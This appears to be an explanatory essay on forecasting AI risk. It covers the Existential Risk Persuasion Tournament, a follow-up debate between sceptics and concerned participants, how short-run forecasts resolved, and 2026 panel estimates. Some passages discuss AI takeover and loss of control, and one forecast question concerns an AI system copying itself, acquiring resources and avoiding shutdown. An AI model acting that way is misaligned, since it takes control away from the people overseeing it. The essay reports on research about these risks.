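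An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, doubted that the tournament's participants would have changed their estimates as much, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities. The commenter replied that the effect could be smaller than a millionfold and still be huge. If using odds had cut the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the employee would still have been right that the effect was smaller. By September 2024, FRI hadn't tried the experiment on either group.

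The experts' medians only partly fit the anchoring theory. Their first-round median for extinction was 6%, close to the repeated 5%. Their final medians were 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, so debate moved them away from the supposed anchor, and they clearly distinguished between the two outcomes. Both groups had access to the same list, so it can't explain the gap unless superforecasters are much harder to anchor, which nobody had tested.

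Anchors may have held some estimates down. One participant, who had put AI extinction at 22%, thought that others treated Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the "doomer" position and didn't want to look crazier than that. Another recalled that about an eighth of their group used Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps, but with their own numbers. This person suspected that the method tends to produce answers around 5%, because people who can't picture a step clearly tend to give it a probability closer to 50%. Six steps at 60% each, for example, give 4.7%.

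### Whose expertise counts

Another reader of Hadshar's post suggested something simpler: maybe the AI experts gave better answers because they knew about AI.

The commenter who had proposed anchoring replied that superforecasters had beaten the CIA despite its knowledge of geopolitics. The commenter argued that superforecasters do well because they are good at combining other people's opinions, including experts', and asked why they were unconvinced after seeing what AI researchers thought.

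The other commenter answered that geopolitics is unusually well suited to forecasting by outsiders. Everyone grows up with news about wars and elections, so most people have a passable understanding of how states behave. Past conflicts and elections also provide base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. With AI, people have much less background knowledge and far fewer past cases to draw on, and the forecasts concern systems that nobody has built. The commenter added that the superforecasters already seemed to have done worse at forecasting the cost of the largest AI training run.

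The first commenter then argued that extinction from AI is partly a geopolitical question. A rogue AI trying to kill everyone would have to win some kind of struggle against humanity, and someone who builds language models has no special knowledge of wars or future weapons. The commenter would take such a person seriously on AI development, but not on whether an AI could build all-powerful nanomachines and take over the planet in a month.

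Both have a point, because the risk depends on how capable AI becomes and on what happens when people try to stop it. AI researchers are better placed to forecast capability. It is less clear who can better forecast whether people could stop AI, since that also depends on how capable it is. The well-known comparison with CIA analysts is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Another commenter pointed out that it used a sophisticated algorithm to combine the superforecasters' answers but a thinly traded prediction market to combine the analysts'. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

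The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate overall on 38 short-run questions from the tournament.

### Complaints about the participants

Some participants thought the whole exercise was poor. They gave their accounts in comments on *Astral Codex Ten*, psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, and a reader copied several of them under Hadshar's post.

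The participant magic9mushroom believed that FRI had counted them as a superforecaster, "but I'm really not". One man in their group held that humanity couldn't go extinct unless God ended the world, and only about a third of the members joined the discussion. Dogiv had seen people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one person estimate that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. Sergio had seen similar answers and concluded that FRI hadn't been strict about whom it called a superforecaster. Jacob, who said he had no relevant qualifications, was admitted but soon lost interest. But sclmlw thought the best discussions came in the later stages, after people like Jacob had given up.

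FRI's definition of a superforecaster is stricter than these stories suggest, since Hadshar limits the term to people with a good record in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project tournaments. FRI put everyone else in the expert group, so it presumably counted Jacob as an expert, if it counted him at all. It may also have counted magic9mushroom as an expert, since they were only guessing at their own category. If so, the stories are more of a problem for the experts' numbers than for the superforecasters'.

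Karger accepted part of the criticism. He had read the discussions as they happened, and told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He saw good and bad engagement in both groups, but thought FRI had still got more out of its participants than any earlier study of these risks. He agreed that dropout was a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, that FRI had recruited experts in a somewhat ad hoc way, and that it should have asked fewer questions.

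McCluskey had the same complaint about the questions. There were 59, and the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15, preferably more. He would rather have spent the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He thought the discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, but it went on for nearly three months. Damien Laird, another participant, doubted that written comment threads could handle such a complex topic and kept wanting to set up calls.

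These accounts prove that some participants were careless and some arguments were bad, but they can't show how common this was, because people with a grievance are more likely to comment. A few absurd answers also have little effect on a median. If the ten lowest of the 88 superforecasters' answers were all nonsense, deleting them would move the median up by only five places. And the superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, which presumably takes some effort, gave lower estimates of AI risk than the rest. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation for the superforecasters' low estimates, though it is a decent one for why the debate achieved so little.

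### Samotsvety's 25%

Forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates. Samotsvety (2022), a small group of forecasters with a strong reputation, published a 25% estimate for misaligned AI takeover by 2100 in September 2022, while the tournament was still running. That is more than ten times the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for AI catastrophe.

The two are hard to compare, partly because a takeover needn't meet FRI's definition of a catastrophe. Samotsvety's figure also assumes that no other catastrophe comes before sufficiently advanced AI, which raises it somewhat. It combines the answers of about a dozen people, more than half of whom had been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, so the selection argument applies to them even more strongly. One reply on the forum favoured the XPT for its larger sample and its incentives, but guessed that Samotsvety's members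 had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology.

Timelines explain some of the difference. In January 2023, Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, while the XPT superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, which is a stricter test. But timelines can't explain all of the difference. Samotsvety gave an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100, so its members expected roughly three in ten futures with transformative AI to end in takeover. The XPT superforecasters, told to assume transformative AI by 2070, gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Much of the remaining difference may depend on how often the superforecasters thought a takeover would leave people alive, which FRI hadn't asked.

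### Extinction or loss of control

In response to the teams' arguments about remote villages, one reader asked Hadshar how likely the forecasters would have thought it that humanity permanently loses control of its future, even if not everyone dies. The reader guessed that the probability would fall between the figures for extinction and catastrophe. It could easily be higher than both, because a takeover that spares most people would not count as extinction or catastrophe.

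A member of the team replied that FRI had probably chosen extinction and catastrophe because they were easier to define. People can count deaths but may never agree on when humanity lost control. FRI had since asked about a broader range of outcomes in a follow-up project on AI.

This choice can't explain the gap by itself, since both groups answered the same questions. It might have contributed if the experts mainly feared an AI takeover and didn't carefully separate it from extinction in their forecasts, but nobody had evidence of this.

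Another commenter wanted future tournaments to cover three more outcomes: a dictatorship that uses AI to take over the world, a world in which life is worse for most people with little hope of improvement, and permanent loss of control to AI. The commenter thought that when loss of control became irreversible mattered more than when disaster followed, partly because nobody can predict what happens after control is lost. If AI took control in 2095 and humanity died out in 2110, FRI's question about extinction by 2100 would resolve as "no".

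## What later studies and results showed, 2024 to 2026

Before FRI published the tournament results, it ran a follow-up that tested several of these explanations. In April and May 2023 it gathered 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them argue for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this format an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds.

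The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the XPT. Each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had stood out for good reasoning. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance above 10%. FRI found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

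FRI tried hard to make the two sides engage. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them put questions to experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise the opponent's position. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Ord does, counting only extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

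| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. Forecasts moved only a little, and mostly not because of persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them credited the policy response to AI that spring, just after GPT-4 came out. Only one mentioned learning about the base rate, meaning how often other species died out after humans arrived.

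Both sides could summarise the other's case well and still didn't accept it, which makes it hard to blame the gap in the XPT forecasts on bored participants or badly presented arguments.

But the Forecasting Research Institute had picked the sceptics for their scepticism, and readers argued about this in the comments on its announcement. A superforecaster from the original tournament thought that careful people rejecting a long argument twice, as they now had, was a bad sign for the argument. A participant in the follow-up replied that failing to convince people chosen for their confident disagreement is much weaker evidence than failing to convince random superforecasters. One of the two domain experts on the sceptical side thought the result was still informative, because 80 hours of debate could have exposed holes in the sceptics' thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points. That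 seems right, but the result is better evidence about entrenched sceptics than about the average superforecaster.

### What could change their minds by 2030

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, due by 2030, would shift their beliefs about 2100. They and FRI came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for about an hour's work each.

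One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

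An example in FRI's report helps explain why the effect is so small. A sceptic starts with an estimate of 1% and gives some warning event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The event more than triples the estimate but leaves it far below 20%. FRI also points out that a question likely to settle a big disagreement probably doesn't exist, because people who knew of one would already disagree less.

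The two sides also cared about different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared about lethal new technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability mattered surprisingly little to either side. This fits with what FRI heard from XPT forecasters in May 2023, that GPT-4 had changed few of their minds.

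One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. FRI prefers the explanation that people would take such a change as a sign of important new information, though they might also just follow their friends.

### Closer agreement about the next thousand years

In the follow-up, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. These forecasts contradict the simplest version of what many people suspected in 2023, that superforecasters simply expected powerful AI to arrive later.

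The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future and have as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would keep requiring people. So part of the gap between the groups comes from disagreement about when AI would become dominant, not about when it would be able to do most jobs.

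The sceptics and the concerned group gave much closer forecasts when FRI asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The median probability that at least one of these harms would occur was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group.

FRI changed both the time period and the outcomes, so the answers don't show how much each change mattered. Someone could give a 30% forecast mainly because they expected prolonged misery without mass deaths. Still, people who give a 30% chance of severe harm aren't confident that AI will be safe. Several sceptics objected to being seen as unconcerned, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

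FRI also tested the argument about survivors in remote places by asking for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, a ratio of 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe. On a logarithmic scale, the gap is about a third smaller, and disagreement about whether people in remote places would survive can't explain the remaining two-thirds.

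Loss of control was harder to test. One commenter thought FRI's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the cases they expected from an AI takeover, because AI systems in charge might run a booming economy and keep some people alive. FRI replied that it had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for judging when humanity's potential had been lost.

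Rosenberg and colleagues found different starting points behind these disagreements. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continent. It also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

A commenter suggested that this last difference might have nothing to do with temperament. People who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the historical record, but people who expect a break with it need an argument with several steps to explain why. The superforecaster mentioned above accepted this but didn't think it helped the concerned side, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them.

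### A less flattering explanation

When Karger and colleagues published the tournament results in a journal in 2025, they offered another explanation for why four months of discussion moved neither side. This would be puzzling if participants had been ideal Bayesians who updated on faint clues about the distant future, but less so if they had limited time and attention and looked for evidence that confirmed their views. The temptation to do that would be greatest on long-range questions, where forecasters won't soon be proved wrong.

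The participants who argued most strongly that AI is dangerous made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not especially extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

That second finding supports the suspicion that worried participants got poor reciprocal scores because they assumed others shared their views. It weakens the case for preferring the best scorers' low estimates.

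However, both findings are ambiguous evidence of confirmation-seeking. An unbiased person who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2050s will also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. People often wrongly assume that others agree with them, even when their own opinions are correct. Both findings also concern only the worried participants, but the theory should apply equally to the sceptics, who barely changed their forecasts either.

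Even ideal Bayesians can still disagree widely after seeing the same evidence if they begin with very different assumptions and the evidence is weak. The starting points that Rosenberg and colleagues describe could produce this kind of disagreement. Karger and colleagues claim only that their evidence is consistent with this explanation.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-run questions had answers. AI had progressed faster than either group expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

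| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio measures how much that result favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get about 65 to 1. Someone who initially favoured neither group would then be almost certain that the experts had understood AI progress better.

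But the four questions aren't independent, because they all depended on how quickly AI models would improve at reasoning and language, and two of them tested mathematics. A forecaster who underestimated that progress in 2022 would have missed all four. If they were effectively a single question, the ratio would be between 2 and 4. The results favour the experts, but by much less than 65 to 1.

The experts weren't especially accurate either, since they gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. They forecast the first Olympiad gold for 2030, and the superforecasters forecast it for 2035. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

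On the climate questions, unlike the AI questions, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields, experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters did, which suggests that optimism about their own technology may have helped the experts' AI forecasts as much as knowledge did.

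The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is well within chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which simple algorithms predict well and which do little to distinguish good forecasters from mediocre ones.

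FRI then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their accuracy, but it doesn't support the experts' 3% either. However, FRI measured accuracy over the whole set of questions, so forecasting AI well could still be linked to worrying about it.

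Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

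Forecasters are sometimes accurate, at least over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The forecast for a test of simple computer tasks was too low, at 60% compared with an actual score of 72.6%.

### New forecasts of AI risk in 2026

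The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel for the chance of an AI catastrophe, using almost the same definition as the XPT. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' answers under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall estimates and a set of forecasts by AI models.

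| Probability of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models (median) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

LEAP's experts gave an overall figure for 2100 that is less than half of the 12% the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI has advanced much faster than people expected. LEAP surveyed different people, so the lower figure doesn't mean that experts have become less worried. If the selection of participants raised the XPT figure, as commenters suspected in 2023, we would expect a broader panel to give lower numbers.

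FRI's summary has no superforecaster median for AI catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the earlier gap between superforecasters and experts remains. Superforecasters were more worried than experts about a less extreme outcome, giving a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

The difference over timelines has also disappeared. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. LEAP defines AGI by its performance in non-physical jobs. If AGI arrives, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters expected AI to reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight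 hours by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

If superforecasters gave low estimates in 2022 in large part because they expected advanced AI to arrive late, their estimates should now be higher. Of the two scenarios put to the experts, their risk estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, which suggests how much speed could matter.

The AI models' 12.3% is almost the same as the XPT experts' 12%. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's forecasting test, so the models' numbers deserve some attention. But the models were trained on human writing, which includes plenty of argument about AI risk, so their estimate isn't independent. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to less traditional questions. It is also unclear how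 well superforecasters' accuracy carries over to questions about 2100.

Some insiders give far higher estimates than any of these medians. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. Harford is unimpressed by the habit of putting a number on such a complicated question. The very low estimates are doubtful too, and in 2025 FRI listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its planned projects.

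### The AGI question for 2030

The XPT's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

Recent progress makes 1% look too low. Todd reports that AI reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026 and had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October. LEAP's forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and a model passed three hours in May.

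A "yes" is still far from certain. Todd notes that AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment, and Bostrom may want to see more than mathematics and programming. The median forecasts of LEAP's experts in spring 2026 imply roughly a 20% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists by 2039, though they answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

A "yes" would be much stronger evidence than a "no". It would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, whereas a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought "no" was very likely.
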